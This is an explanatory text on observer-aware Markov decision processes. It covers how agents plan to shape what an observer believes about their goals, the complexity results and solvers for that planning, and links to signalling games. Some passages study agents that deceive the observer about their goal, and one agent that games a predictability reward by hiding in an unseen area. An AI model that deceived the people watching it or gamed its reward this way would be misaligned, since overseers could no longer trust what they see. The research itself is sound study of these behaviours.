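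With this update, an observer also learns from not seeing the agent. Suppose an agent bound for the middle goal would step into a visible cell with probability 0.9, and one bound for the left goal with probability 0.2. If the observer starts with even odds and sees nothing, its belief in the left goal rises to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.1) ≈ 0.89. If the observer notices an agent in a visible cell only half the time, seeing nothing is weaker evidence, and the belief rises only to 0.62. In a small maze from Lepers and colleagues, the agent stays out of a visible cell on the way to the middle goal, and the observer's belief in that goal falls.

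### Every OAMDP with a noisy-rational observer has an equivalent

The new model uses a single MDP for the observer's expectations, whereas the original uses one for each type. Lepers and colleagues prove that any OAMDP with the noisy-rational update has a counterpart in the new model with the same optimal policies.

The proof makes the type a hidden part of the state, so each new state is a pair (s, θ). The type never changes, and the transitions and rewards for each pair are those the observer attributes to type θ. The observer sees s but not θ, which is the target. Solving this one large MDP is the same as solving the separate MDPs, so the observer expects the same behaviour as before and draws the same conclusions.

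The real agent may move or finish in a way that matches none of the observer's types. Lepers and colleagues therefore add a fake type with the real transitions and end states, and start the agent in the pair (s₀, fake). The observer gives the fake type a probability of zero, and it stays at zero under Bayes' rule. They remark that the fake type is in a sense the agent's actual type, which the observer overlooks.

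This construction leaves the agent's choice of action to π̂ and uses O only to describe what the observer can see, unlike the failed attempt to turn an OAMDP into a POMDP.

### What agents do when they are partly hidden

Lepers and colleagues tested the model in mazes with a penalty of 0.01 for each move and 1 for walking into a wall. The legibility maze is an open space with three possible goals and a single row of visible cells between the start and the goals. The observer also knows when the agent has finished. In a separate test of legibility, the observer notices the agent in a visible cell only half the time. The predictability maze has one known goal and only three visible cells, including the goal.

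The table compares the observer-aware policy with the optimal policy for the task. The first two columns of figures give the value under the reward in use, which for legibility and action predictability includes the task reward. The last two give the value for the task alone.

| Behaviour | Observer-aware | Task-optimal | Task value, observer-aware | Task value, task-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
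| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −4.12 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −3.56 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Legibility, unreliable sight | −3.02 | −3.26 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −1.51 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Action predictability | −1.61 | −3.41 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| State predictability | −2.46 | −8.40 | −0.17 | −0.13 |

State predictability improves the most, with the discounted number of wrong guesses falling by about 70%. Legibility for the left goal improves by only 13%, but this takes only about two extra moves, compared with about eight for the middle goal. Explicability and action predictability improve with almost no loss in task performance.

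An agent that made all the mistakes the observer allows for would score −6.76 on legibility for the left goal. Carrying out the task without mistakes raises the score to −4.12, and planning around the observer raises it further by a smaller amount.

On its way to the left goal, the legible agent avoids the visible cell straight ahead, where a sighting would slightly favour the middle goal, and goes to the leftmost visible cell. It steps out of sight and returns to that cell several times before leaving for the goal. Each sighting there makes the left goal seem more likely. So does each disappearance, because an agent bound for another goal would probably have moved along the visible row.

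These returns make sense because the rest of the route is hidden, so any doubt the observer has when the agent disappears adds a penalty at every later step. Suppose this penalty is 0.2 per step, and a two-step return halves it. The return adds a penalty of at most 0.42, including the two moves, and then saves 0.1 on each remaining step, so it is worthwhile if the agent has at least five steps left. In a smaller maze, where the goal is close to the visible row, the agent goes straight to the goal without returning.

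A person might well think this robot was lost. The simulated observer doesn't, partly because it considers only the three goals and not the possibility that the robot moves at random. It also expects a fair number of mistakes. Lepers and colleagues set the temperature to 0.01, or β = 100, but a step away from the goal wastes only two moves, or about 0.02 in value. The observer therefore considers such a step only about exp(2) ≈ 7.4 times less likely than a step toward the goal.

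The explicable agent uses the same row differently, going directly to the visible cell straight ahead. That cell fits all three goals, but an agent wandering at random would be unlikely to be there. The explicable agent then hurries to its goal, leaving the observer unsure which of the three it is.

When sight is unreliable, the legible agent may also change its route. It can take a short path with few visible cells or a longer one with more. It takes the short path if the observer never misses it in a visible cell, but the longer one if the observer misses it half the time. At that rate, the observer has a 0.5 chance of noticing an agent that crosses one visible cell and a 0.875 chance if it crosses three, so the longer path saves the agent from waiting until the observer notices it.

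Action-predictable agents are also no longer guaranteed to finish when the observer has limited sight. When Lepers and colleagues rewarded action predictability alone, the agent went to a hidden part of the maze and repeatedly chose "down". The observer believed the agent was somewhere else, where "down" was the right move, so it kept predicting the action correctly. An observer who could see the agent's position would have expected a different action.

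Adding the task reward solved this. An agent in this maze can stay in place only by walking into a wall, and doing so forever brings a total discounted penalty of 100 with γ = 0.99. The agent now passes through a visible cell early, so the observer can see which way it is going, and continues to the goal. The state-predictable agent takes a similar route but steps back once or twice. The observer thinks the agent may well have moved backward by mistake, so the agent can make that guess correct by stepping back.

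Legibility needed the task reward as well, because once the observer is nearly certain of the goal, the agent loses very little by delaying, and the planner has trouble finding a policy that finishes. Explicability did not need it in these mazes, because looking normal requires the agent to finish about as quickly as the observer expects.

### Hidden facts about the world

The target does not have to concern the agent. Lepers and colleagues give the example of an office with two doors that the observer cannot see and that may be locked. The agent can take a short route and reappear at one point, or take a longer route through both doors and reappear at another. If it takes the longer route, the observer learns that neither door is locked. The short route would also get the agent to its destination, but it would slightly raise the observer's belief that the second door is locked.

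In another example, an agent looks for an intruder in a building that the observer cannot fully see. The observer expects the agent to approach the intruder, so the agent can reveal the intruder's position by taking a route that the observer can see. The hidden fact may also change during the task. A robot with several jobs can take a longer but more visible path to show which job it is working on, so that a human partner knows when to step in. The designer makes the current job part of the state, and the filtering update allows for the robot having moved on to the next job while out of sight.

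## Computing a policy and how hard it is

In all of these models, a planner has to choose actions now to influence what the observer will believe later. Complexity theory usually measures difficulty with yes-or-no questions, so Miura and Zilberstein turn planning into one. Given an OAMDP with a Bayesian observer, a horizon H and a threshold K, they ask whether there is a history-dependent policy whose value is at least K. Computing the best achievable value is at least as hard as answering this question, because comparing that value with K gives the answer.

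The answer depends on three classes of problem, called P, NP and PSPACE. A problem is in P if a computer can solve it in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Here the size is the length of the tables for T and P̂ and the other parts of the model. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. For example, finding truth values that make a long logical formula true may be hard, but checking proposed values is easy. A problem is in PSPACE if a computer can solve it with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes all of NP, because a computer can try every possible short proof in turn, reusing the same memory.

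A problem is hard for a class if a computer can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time, and complete if it also belongs to the class. Miura and Zilberstein prove that their question is PSPACE-complete. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for any PSPACE-complete problem, and finding one would give a polynomial-time method for every problem in NP.

### Searching with little memory

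The question is in PSPACE because a computer can explore everything that might happen within the horizon one branch at a time. The possibilities form a tree, in which the agent's possible actions branch out from the start, the possible outcomes branch out from each action, and so on for H steps. At each point the computer keeps the best total found so far, and it erases each branch after exploring it. In the crosswalk problem, a search ten steps ahead may pass through ten billion histories, but the computer only needs to store the ten steps of the current branch and a few running totals for each step.

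The argument requires H to be polynomial in the size of the problem and the reward to be computable in polynomial memory. Miura and Zilberstein adapt it from a 1987 proof by Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis. According to *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that POMDPs with a polynomial horizon are PSPACE-complete. OAMDPs and POMDPs are therefore equally hard in this sense, and a computer can translate one into the other through logical formulas. Miura and Zilberstein do not expect the translation to help in practice, because the resulting POMDP would have no obvious connection to the original problem.

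### The observer's belief as a memory

The other half of the proof translates quantified Boolean formulas into OAMDPs. An example of such a formula is "there is an x₁ such that for all x₂, x₁ or x₂", where x₁ and x₂ are each true or false. This formula is true because setting x₁ to true makes "x₁ or x₂" true whatever x₂ is. Deciding whether a quantified Boolean formula is true is a standard PSPACE-complete problem.

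In the translation, the agent passes through the variables in order. At a "there is" variable, it chooses the value. At a "for all" variable, both actions have the same effect, which is to make the variable true or false with equal probability. The state records only the latest value, so Miura and Zilberstein use the observer's belief to record the earlier ones. There is one type θᵢ for each variable xᵢ, and the observer considers it impossible for an agent of type θᵢ to make xᵢ false, so if xᵢ becomes false, the belief in θᵢ drops to zero and stays there. The belief in a further type, θ_∞, drops to zero when all the variables have values, and a dummy type ensures that the observer's belief in at least one type is always above zero.

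For the formula above, the observer starts with a belief of ¼ in each of θ₁, θ₂, θ_∞ and the dummy. If the surviving types always have equal likelihoods, Bayes' rule just removes a type and rescales the rest. The table shows the four possible endings, with a reward of 1 if the recorded values make the formula true.

| x₁ (agent) | x₂ (chance) | b(θ₁) | b(θ₂) | b(dummy) | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
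| True | True | ⅓ | ⅓ | ⅓ | 1 |
| True | False | ½ | 0 | ½ | 1 |
| False | True | 0 | ½ | ½ | 1 |
| False | False | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If the agent makes x₁ true, it is certain to get the reward, so its value is 1, compared with ½ if it makes x₁ false. With K = 1, the answer to the planning question is therefore yes, which is correct because the formula is true. If the formula were "there is x₁ such that for all x₂, x₁ and x₂", the agent could achieve at most ½ and the answer would be no. In general, a policy has value 1 only if it succeeds however chance sets the "for all" variables, and the formula is true exactly when such a policy exists.

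In this construction, a formula with 40 variables needs an OAMDP with only 83 states and 42 types. But the variables can be set in more than a trillion ways, and each setting leads to a different final belief, so replacing histories with state-belief pairs doesn't help. In the two-goal example, by contrast, the order of the steps doesn't affect the final belief. Ten steps give 1,024 possible histories but only 11 possible beliefs, so a planner can merge nearly all of the histories.

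The proof does not show that planning with a smooth legibility reward is PSPACE-hard, because its reward depends on whether each belief is exactly zero. Under any of the belief rewards for legibility, an agent gains almost nothing when the belief in a wrong type falls from one in a billion to zero. A noisy-rational observer also gives every action a positive probability, so its beliefs never reach zero unless the types differ in what they can do.

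The proof probably doesn't need exact zeros. If a false value halved the belief in θᵢ relative to the dummy type, the reward function could recover the value from the ratio of the two beliefs. But it would still have to evaluate a whole logical formula, which a reward based only on the distance to one target belief cannot do. A proof for legibility would have to encode the formula in the states and likelihoods instead.

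The result carries over to the later models. Miura and Zilberstein get the same hardness for communicative OAMDPs, because an OAMDP is a communicative OAMDP in which silence is the only message. Lepers and colleagues get it for observers with limited sight from their translation, which makes the type a hidden part of the state. In both cases, the problem is still in PSPACE because the agent can search its tree one branch at a time.

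### Simpler policies and predictable worlds

One might hope to make planning easier by considering only stationary policies, which ignore the history, or only problems without chance. Miura and Zilberstein show that the question is still NP-hard with both restrictions at once. Their proof uses 3SAT, the problem of whether some choice of truth values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause offers three alternatives. An example with two clauses is

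(x₁ or x₂ or x₃) and (not x₁ or x₂ or x₄)

The agent goes through the clauses in order and chooses a value at each appearance of a variable. If the value satisfies the clause, the agent moves on to the next clause. If all three choices fail, it enters a state it cannot leave. Each appearance has its own state, so the agent could make x₁ true in the first clause and false in the second. To rule this out, the observer's belief again records the choices, and the agent receives its reward only if it reaches the end and has given every variable the same value throughout.

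The agent visits each of these states at most once, so it gains nothing by remembering the past. Deterministic problems are therefore NP-hard for history-dependent policies as well. Without chance, however, a plan is a single sequence of actions. If the reward is quick to compute, a computer can check the plan's value by running through it once, so the deterministic question is in NP and in this respect easier than the general one. The PSPACE proof uses chance to represent "for all".

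### Why the standard methods fail

Value iteration is the usual way to solve an MDP. It keeps one number for each state and repeatedly recalculates it from the rewards and the numbers for the next states, until the numbers hardly change. In an OAMDP, one number per state is not enough, because the two braking cars are in the same state but can have different expected rewards. One number for each state-belief pair would be enough, but there are infinitely many pairs.

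POMDP planners have to handle a continuum of beliefs too, and many rely on the value function being piecewise linear and convex. Suppose a lost robot follows a fixed plan that is worth 4 if it started in the west and 10 if it started in the east. If it believes with probability p that it started in the east, the plan is worth 4(1 − p) + 10p, a straight line in p. With several plans to choose from, the robot can take the best one for its belief, so the value function is the upper edge of a set of straight lines. A planner can store this function exactly as a list of vectors, one for each useful plan, and each new vector may improve the estimate for many beliefs at once.

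In an OAMDP, the pieces need not be straight, even if the reward is. In the two-goal example, suppose that only the observer's belief in Y after the next step counts, so the best move is a step toward Y. With β = 1, this step leaves beliefs of 0 and 1 unchanged but raises a belief of 0.5 to 0.731. A straight line between the endpoints would give 0.5 in the middle. The curve therefore rises above that line, which the upper edge of a set of lines cannot do.

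The difference arises because the divisor in Bayes' rule cancels in a POMDP but not in an OAMDP. A POMDP agent's belief determines both the probability of each observation and the updated belief that follows. Multiplying the two cancels the divisor and leaves a linear function of the original belief. An OAMDP agent knows the true state and its own next action, so the observer's belief doesn't affect the probability of the next state, and the divisor remains.

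### Jumps in the value

The value function can also have sudden jumps. Lepers and colleagues describe these local discontinuities as a property that their model inherits from OAMDPs, and credit the finding to Miura and colleagues' 2024 work on approximation. One possible source of a jump is Bayes' rule. Suppose the observer thinks that an incapable robot could never lift the awkward block R, and the robot's reward after the lift is the observer's belief that it is capable. If that belief starts at one in a million, a single lift raises it to 1. If it starts at exactly zero, Bayes' rule would require dividing zero by zero. A planner might then leave the belief at zero, in which case the value of lifting R jumps from 0 to 1 as soon as the starting belief is above zero.

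A noisy-rational observer who gives every possible move a positive likelihood does not cause jumps of this kind, but the value can still change steeply with the observer's belief. In the two-goal example with β = 3, five steps toward Y multiply the odds on Y by about 3.3 million. An observer whose belief in Y starts at one in a million ends at 0.77, while one who starts at zero stays there. A planner that treats nearly equal beliefs as having nearly equal values would make large errors here.

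### Searching from the start

The agent starts in one known state with one known belief and can reach only finitely many state-belief pairs within the horizon, so a planner does not need the value for every belief. Miura and Zilberstein therefore use two methods that search forward from the start.

AO\* builds a graph in which the agent's choices alternate with chance outcomes. At each stage, it extends the partial plan that currently looks best by expanding one of its unexplored endpoints, then updates the value estimates back to the start. A heuristic estimates the value of the unexplored parts. If these estimates are never too pessimistic, AO\* will find an optimal policy, and it can skip any branch whose optimistic estimate is worse than the best plan's value. Good optimistic estimates are hard to find for observer-aware behaviour because they require knowing how quickly the observer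 could be convinced. Miura and Zilberstein used no heuristic.

UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search, estimates values by running many simulations from the start. At each choice it picks the action with the highest score

Q(s, a) + C √(2 ln N(s) / N(s, a))

Here Q is the action's average return so far, N(s) is the number of visits to this point in the tree, and N(s, a) is the number of times the search has tried the action there. The second term favours actions the search has rarely tried, and C controls how strongly.

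Suppose that, in 100 visits, UCT has tried braking 90 times with an average of −3 and coasting 10 times with an average of −4. With C = 1, the scores are −2.68 and −3.04, so UCT tries braking again. The effect of C depends on the units of the reward, so Miura and Zilberstein set it to the current estimate of the action's value. If C is 3 for braking and 4 for coasting, the scores become −2.04 and −0.16, so UCT tries coasting instead.

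When a simulation reaches a new point in the tree, UCT estimates that point's value by following a simple base policy from there. Miura and Zilberstein used the optimal policy for the task as the base policy and averaged ten runs. With no simulations, UCT follows this base policy, and with enough of them it finds the optimal observer-aware policy. If it stops before then, there is no guarantee of how close its policy is to optimal.

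AO\* and UCT were both tested on the maze, the blocks problem and the two crosswalk problems, with a limit of 60 minutes and 2 GB of memory. AO\* failed to solve the legibility problem in the maze and the crosswalk problem in which the pedestrian wonders whether the car is aware. It did better on the blocks problem, where it could discard a significant part of the search space. UCT, with up to 100,000 simulations, improved on the base policy in every problem except explicability in the maze, where the base policy was already optimal.

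A longer horizon generally made the problems harder, as expected from the growing tree. The two exceptions were the robot that shows it can handle block R while avoiding looking random, and the crosswalk problem in which the pedestrian wonders how far away the crosswalk is. In both, the agent could change the observer's belief enough in the first few steps that later steps added little difficulty.

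The reported times don't include solving the observer's MDP for each type. The crosswalk requires only two of these MDPs, with 1,705 states each, but the work grows with the number of types. Miura and Zilberstein called the experiments initial and intended them to show whether approximate planning was feasible.

### Choosing the message separately

Messages make the search tree wider. In the maze with five goals, the agent has nine moves and five messages, counting silence, for 45 combinations. Ordinary UCT has to try each combination at least once at each node before it can favour the better ones. Many of these trials are wasteful. For example, if the agent wants the observer to know that it is heading for a green goal, "blue" is a bad message whichever way it moves.

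Miura and Zilberstein therefore split each choice in two. In one version, UCT first picks a message and then a move. After trying each of the five messages, it has a rough estimate for "blue" and can mostly avoid that message without trying it with all nine moves. In the other version, UCT picks the move first. The base policy never sends messages, so when the search tries a new message, it combines the message with the base policy's move for one step and sends no messages afterwards.

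The experiments compared the two versions with ordinary UCT on 60 random mazes and 30 random recycling problems, with 10,000 simulations per decision. The agent tried to reveal its goal in half of the mazes and to hide it in the other half. Splitting helped most clearly in the recycling problems and made less difference in the mazes. It worsened results in only a few of the problems.

### Belief grids

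UCT evaluates one branch of the tree at a time. Miura and colleagues propose two algorithms that divide the observer's beliefs into a regular grid, so that a planner can reuse results across branches that lead to similar beliefs. The first, Grid-VI, runs value iteration on the grid.

In the crosswalk problem, a grid with steps of 0.1 has 11 beliefs for each state, or 18,755 state-belief pairs, whatever the planning horizon. An updated belief will usually fall between grid points. In the two-goal example, one step takes the belief from 0.5 to 0.731, so a planner might combine the values stored for 0.7 and 0.8. This works well where the value changes smoothly, but if the value jumps just above zero, no combination of the values at 0 and 0.1 will be accurate between them.

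Grids have long been used for POMDPs, but they soon become too large. Bonet's *An ε-Optimal Grid-Based Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* gives a method that comes within any chosen distance of the optimal value, but its running time is exponential in the dimension of the state space. With steps of 0.1, a grid of beliefs over 1,705 states has more than 10²⁵ points. The observer in an OAMDP sees the state and is unsure only of the type, so the size of the grid depends mainly on the number of types. With the same steps, five types need 1,001 beliefs per state and ten types need 92,378. Grids therefore suit OAMDPs with few types much better than most POMDPs.

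Grid-VI updates the whole grid, including pairs that no sensible agent would reach. The second algorithm, Grid-RTDP, is a variant of real-time dynamic programming that concentrates on promising pairs. Real-time dynamic programming simulates the agent from the start, has it take whichever action currently looks best, and updates the values of the pairs it passes through. *Solving POMDPs*, by Bonet and Geffner, discusses a similar method for POMDPs, RTDP-Bel, which updates selected beliefs and stores their values in a table after rounding them.

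Miura and colleagues prove guarantees for their algorithms. They also report that Grid-RTDP has good anytime performance, meaning that it finds a good policy early and improves it given more time. Its anytime performance was comparable to that of the existing approach without guarantees, presumably UCT. The main gain is therefore that a designer gets policies of about the same quality and has some knowledge of how far from optimal they can be.

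### Closing in from above and below

A small grid loses its advantage when the observer's sight is limited, because the observer's belief about the state then has as many dimensions as in a POMDP. Lepers and colleagues adapt heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a POMDP algorithm, to their model. HSVI keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each state-belief pair. The true value at the start lies between its two bounds, so the gap between them limits how far from optimal the policy can be at any point in the search.

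Each round of HSVI is a simulated run. At every pair, the algorithm recalculates both bounds from those of the possible next pairs, then takes the action with the highest upper bound. If the action is worse than it looks, trying it will lower its upper bound, and the algorithm will switch to another. The algorithm then follows the outcome that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty, based on its probability and the gap between its bounds. The run ends when the gap is small enough to ignore, and the algorithm then updates the bounds again in reverse order. Later gaps matter less because of discounting, so with γ = 0.99 and a target gap of 0.001 at the start, a gap of 0.0027 is acceptable after 100 steps.

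In a POMDP, the value function is convex, so HSVI can use each new result to tighten the bounds at other beliefs. Lepers and colleagues cannot do this, and the jumps in the value make it risky to rely on neighbouring beliefs in any other way. Their version stores the bounds for each pair separately, so it has to learn about every pair from scratch.

This makes the initial bounds important. The simplest lower and upper bounds assume the worst and best possible rewards at every step forever. For explicability, where the reward lies between −1 and 0, this gives a range from −100 to 0 when γ = 0.99. The true value in Lepers and colleagues' maze is about −1.05, so the lower bound is very loose. They get a tighter one from any fixed policy that reaches the goal, by assuming the lowest belief reward on each step until the agent arrives and adding the policy's task reward if the objective includes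 it. The task-optimal policy takes about 14 moves, or 13 after discounting, so the lower bound rises from −100 to about −13. When the objective includes the task reward, they also tighten the upper bound by assuming that the agent completes the task optimally while the observer's belief stays at its ideal value.

In tests by Lepers and colleagues, HSVI stopped when the gap at the start fell to 0.001 or after an hour. The improved bounds generally gave a smaller gap at any given time, especially for legibility and explicability, the hardest problems, although the simpler bounds were sometimes ahead for a while. HSVI converged much faster for predictability. They suggest that this is partly because the predictability maze consists mostly of corridors. An agent in an open room can reach the same place by many routes, and the planner may have to consider a different belief for each.

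## Comparison with signalling games and Bayesian games

These planners all take the observer's belief function as given. Game theorists had studied hidden types and what people infer from one another's actions for decades before the OAMDP, but in their models the beliefs are part of the solution. An observer in a game knows what each type of agent stands to gain, so a bluff that every type would make doesn't change the observer's beliefs.

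### Types drawn by chance

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, Harsanyi (1967) wanted to analyse games whose players do not know each other's payoffs. In one of his examples, two competing firms each know their own costs but not their rival's. The first firm's best price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs, on what it thinks the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on without end.

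Harsanyi avoids this regress by adding a lottery that draws a type for each player before play begins, from a probability distribution that everyone knows. Each player sees only its own type and uses the distribution to work out how likely the others' types are. A Bayesian game consists of the players, their possible actions and types, this distribution, and payoffs that can depend on everyone's actions and types. A strategy specifies what a player would do for each type it might have. In a Bayesian equilibrium, each player, whatever its type, does the best it can against the others' strategies.

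A type in this sense can include many things, such as a firm's costs and how much it knows about its rival. Payoffs can even represent a lack of ability, because a move that a player cannot make is equivalent to one that always gives it a terrible result. The robot that loses 3 points instead of 1 when it picks up the awkward block is a mild case of such a lack of ability.

In an OAMDP only the agent has a type. There is no regress of beliefs about beliefs, because the agent knows what the observer believes and the observer does not reason about what the agent thinks of it. The OAMDP also does not use the common distribution. Harsanyi calls the players' beliefs consistent if they can all come from one such distribution. He treats this as the normal case but extends the theory to inconsistent beliefs. The second part of his work includes an example of exploiting an opponent's mistaken beliefs,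 which is close to what a deceptive OAMDP agent does.

### Signalling games

*Signaling Games* (Wolitzky, 2024) gives the standard form of a signalling game, which has two players, a sender and a receiver. Chance draws the sender's type θ from a prior b₀. The sender sees θ and takes an action a. The receiver sees a but not θ, and chooses a response r. Both players' payoffs can depend on θ, a and r.

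A perfect Bayesian equilibrium consists of strategies and beliefs that meet three conditions. Each type of sender chooses an action that is best for it, given how the receiver will respond. After any action a that some type takes, the receiver updates b₀ to b(θ | a) by Bayes' rule and chooses a best response given that belief. The update is the same as in an OAMDP, except that it uses the sender's actual strategy σ in place of the assumed likelihoods P̂. After an action that no type takes, Bayes' rule gives 0/0, so the receiver may hold any belief, but its response must still be best given that belief.

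The strategy σ describes what the sender really does, while P̂ describes what the designer supposes the observer expects.

An equilibrium is separating if each type takes a different action, so that the receiver learns the type, and pooling if all types take the same action, so that the receiver learns nothing. Anything in between is semi-separating.

The classic example is from *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973). Workers in Group I are worth 1 to an employer and workers in Group II are worth 2. The employer cannot tell the groups apart but can see each applicant's level of education, y. Education costs a Group I worker y and a Group II worker y/2, and it does not raise productivity.

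Suppose the employer believes that everyone with education of at least y\* belongs to Group II and everyone else to Group I, and pays them what it thinks they are worth. Workers then have no reason to choose any level of education except 0 or y\*. Group I workers choose 0 if 1 > 2 − y\*, and Group II workers choose y\* if 2 − y\*/2 > 1. Both conditions hold when y\* is between 1 and 2, and the employer's belief is then correct.

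Every y\* in this range gives a separating equilibrium, so there are infinitely many, and some are worse than others. With y\* = 1.5, a Group II worker ends up with 1.25 and a Group I worker with 1. If the groups are the same size and nobody can signal, everyone earns 1.5, so both groups are better off without signalling.

Education can separate the groups only because it costs the more productive workers less. The robot's extra lift of block R relies on the same condition, since a capable robot loses 2 points by making it and an incapable one loses 4. In a game, the extra lift separates the two types if being thought capable is worth between 2 and 4 points. If it is worth more, incapable robots will make the extra lift too, and the observer can no longer use it to tell the types apart. The noisy-rational observer raises its belief that the robot is capable to 0.87 in either case.

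Spence describes an equilibrium as a loop. The employer's beliefs determine wages, wages determine how much education people choose, and the employer later finds out how productive its recruits are. The beliefs are in equilibrium if this evidence does not contradict them. An OAMDP planner takes the observer's beliefs as given and finds the agent's best behaviour, but leaves out the last step, in which the observer learns from that behaviour.

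### The two models part by part

| | Signalling game | OAMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Types | Chance draws one, and the solution covers them all | The observer's hypotheses; the planner solves only for the true one |
| Prior | Both players know it and accept it | The observer's starting belief, which may be wrong |
| Who moves | The sender, then the receiver | The agent, over many steps |
| Source of beliefs | Bayes' rule and the sender's strategy | A belief function fixed in advance |
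| Why the sender cares | The receiver's response affects its payoff | The reward puts a value on the belief |

The first and fourth rows are related. In a game, what a move reveals depends on how often each type would make it. Finding the best move for an agent bound for X therefore also requires working out what an agent bound for Y would do, even if the actual agent is certainly bound for X. In an OAMDP, the assumed likelihoods P̂ specify in advance how likely each type is to make each move.

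The last row does not rule out a game-theoretic model, because game theory also has psychological games, in which payoffs depend directly on what players believe. For example, a diner abroad may leave a tip only because he would feel bad about disappointing a waiter who expected one. He tips if the waiter expects it and keeps his money otherwise, so either expectation can be correct. A psychological game can therefore have a reward just like the one in an OAMDP, but its equilibrium still requires beliefs to match behaviour, which an OAMDP does not require.

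An ordinary signalling game can also make the sender's payoff depend on the receiver's belief, provided the receiver's best response reveals that belief. Wolitzky gives the labour market a payoff of −(r − θ)², where r is the wage and θ is the worker's productivity. The market's best offer is then the productivity it expects, so the wage reveals its belief. Similarly, the observer in the two-goal example could state a probability for X and receive a payoff of minus the squared error. Its best answer is the probability it believes, and the agent's payoff can depend on that answer.

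### The two-goal example as a game

Suppose chance picks the agent's goal with even odds, and the agent takes one step. As before, it loses 1 for stepping toward its own goal or 2 for stepping toward the other, and it gains w times the observer's belief in the wrong goal. With w = 3 and a noisy-rational observer with β = 1, each type does best to step toward the other goal, for a payoff of 0.19, compared with −0.19 for stepping toward its own.

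If both types did this, an observer who knew their strategies would be sure that an agent stepping toward Y was bound for X. The agent bound for X would get −2 for its detour, but it could get 3 − 1 = 2 by going straight, since the observer would then be sure that it was bound for Y. These strategies are therefore not an equilibrium. Miura and Zilberstein acknowledge the difficulty with a similar example, in which an observer who knows about the manipulation sees the agent go to Y and infers that its true goal is X.

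Both types going straight is not an equilibrium either. The observer would infer the agent's type from the direction of each step, so either type could raise its payoff from −1 to 1 by stepping the other way. If the observer kept learning from the agents' latest behaviour and the agents kept replanning, the agents could alternate between these two patterns forever.

In equilibrium the agents have to randomise. Let p be the observer's belief in X after a step toward X, and q its belief in X after a step toward Y. For an agent bound for X, the two steps are worth

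toward X: w(1 − p) − 1

toward Y: w(1 − q) − 2

and it is willing to randomise only if these are equal, which means that p − q = 1/w. An agent bound for Y gets wq − 1 from a step toward Y and wp − 2 from a step toward X, and these are equal under the same condition.

In the symmetric equilibrium, each type steps toward its own goal with the same probability z. Bayes' rule then gives p = z and q = 1 − z, so 2z − 1 = 1/w and

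z = (w + 1) / (2w)

With w = 3, z is 2/3. The agent usually steps toward its true goal, and the observer's belief in the goal it steps toward is also 2/3. If w is 1 or less, deception is not worth the detour and both types go straight. As w grows, z approaches ½ and the step reveals almost nothing about the goal.

Many other equilibria exist, because the condition fixes only the difference between p and q. The table gives three of them for w = 3.

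| Overall share of steps toward X | Probability that an X-bound agent steps toward X | Probability that a Y-bound agent steps toward X | p | q | Payoff if bound for X | Payoff if bound for Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.75 | 0.42 | −0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.625 | 0.58 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |

In the last row, most agents of both types step toward X, so this step is weak evidence about the goal. Agents bound for X benefit because they can go straight there without revealing much. Agents bound for Y must either make a detour or take a step that reveals more. Any overall share between 0 and 1 gives an equilibrium, and the game does not determine which one the players will settle on.

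The OAMDP avoids this multiplicity by assuming a fixed B, chosen by the designer. This choice replaces the shared expectations that players would rely on in a game. Given B, the problem has a single best value, and a planner can look for a policy that achieves it.

An equilibrium can also be described in terms of OAMDPs. Each type's policy solves its own OAMDP, all the OAMDPs share the same B, and B gives the beliefs that an observer who knew these policies would form. With w = 3, a noisy-rational observer with β = ln 2 ≈ 0.69 has the right beliefs for the symmetric equilibrium, since exp(β) = 2 puts the belief at 2/3 after one step. But against this observer both steps have the same value, so a planner has no reason to mix them in a 2:1 ratio. If it breaks the tie by always going straight, the observer's beliefs are wrong again. The right β also depends on the agent's objective, and with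 w = 2 it would be ln 3 ≈ 1.10.

### Narrowing down the equilibria

Game theorists have tried to reduce the number of equilibria by restricting what the receiver may believe after an action nobody was expected to take. In Spence's example with y\* = 1.5, an employer who sees an applicant with an education level of 1.2 believes the applicant is a Group I worker. Since nobody chooses 1.2, the employer never sees evidence against this belief.

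The best-known restriction is the Intuitive Criterion, from a 1987 paper by Cho and Kreps. The encyclopedia article *Signaling Games* (2007) defines it as requiring the receiver to give zero probability to any type that could never gain by departing from the equilibrium. A Group I worker with an education of 1.2 would end up with 0.8 even if the employer mistook them for a Group II worker, and they can have 1 with no education. The employer should therefore conclude that an applicant with an education of 1.2 belongs to Group II. Group II workers can then stop at 1.2, and the same argument applies to any level above 1. This leaves only the separating equilibrium with the least education, where y\* is 1.

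Cho and Kreps also used a game about breakfast. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and the receiver wants to fight only a weak sender. Strong types prefer beer and weak types prefer quiche, but both care more about avoiding a fight. In one pooling equilibrium everyone has beer. In another everyone has quiche, because the receiver would believe that a beer drinker is weak and fight. This belief is odd, because a weak type that already has quiche and no fight could not gain by switching to beer, so the Intuitive Criterion rules out the second equilibrium.

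With three or more types of worker, the Intuitive Criterion no longer selects only the least-cost separating equilibrium. Banks and Sobel (1987) proposed a stronger restriction, divine equilibrium, in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*. Wolitzky also describes D1, a related but stricter criterion. Under D1, the receiver rules out a type after an unexpected action if some other type would do strictly better than in equilibrium under every response that would leave the first type at least as well off as in equilibrium. D1 selects the least-cost separating equilibrium for any number of worker types.

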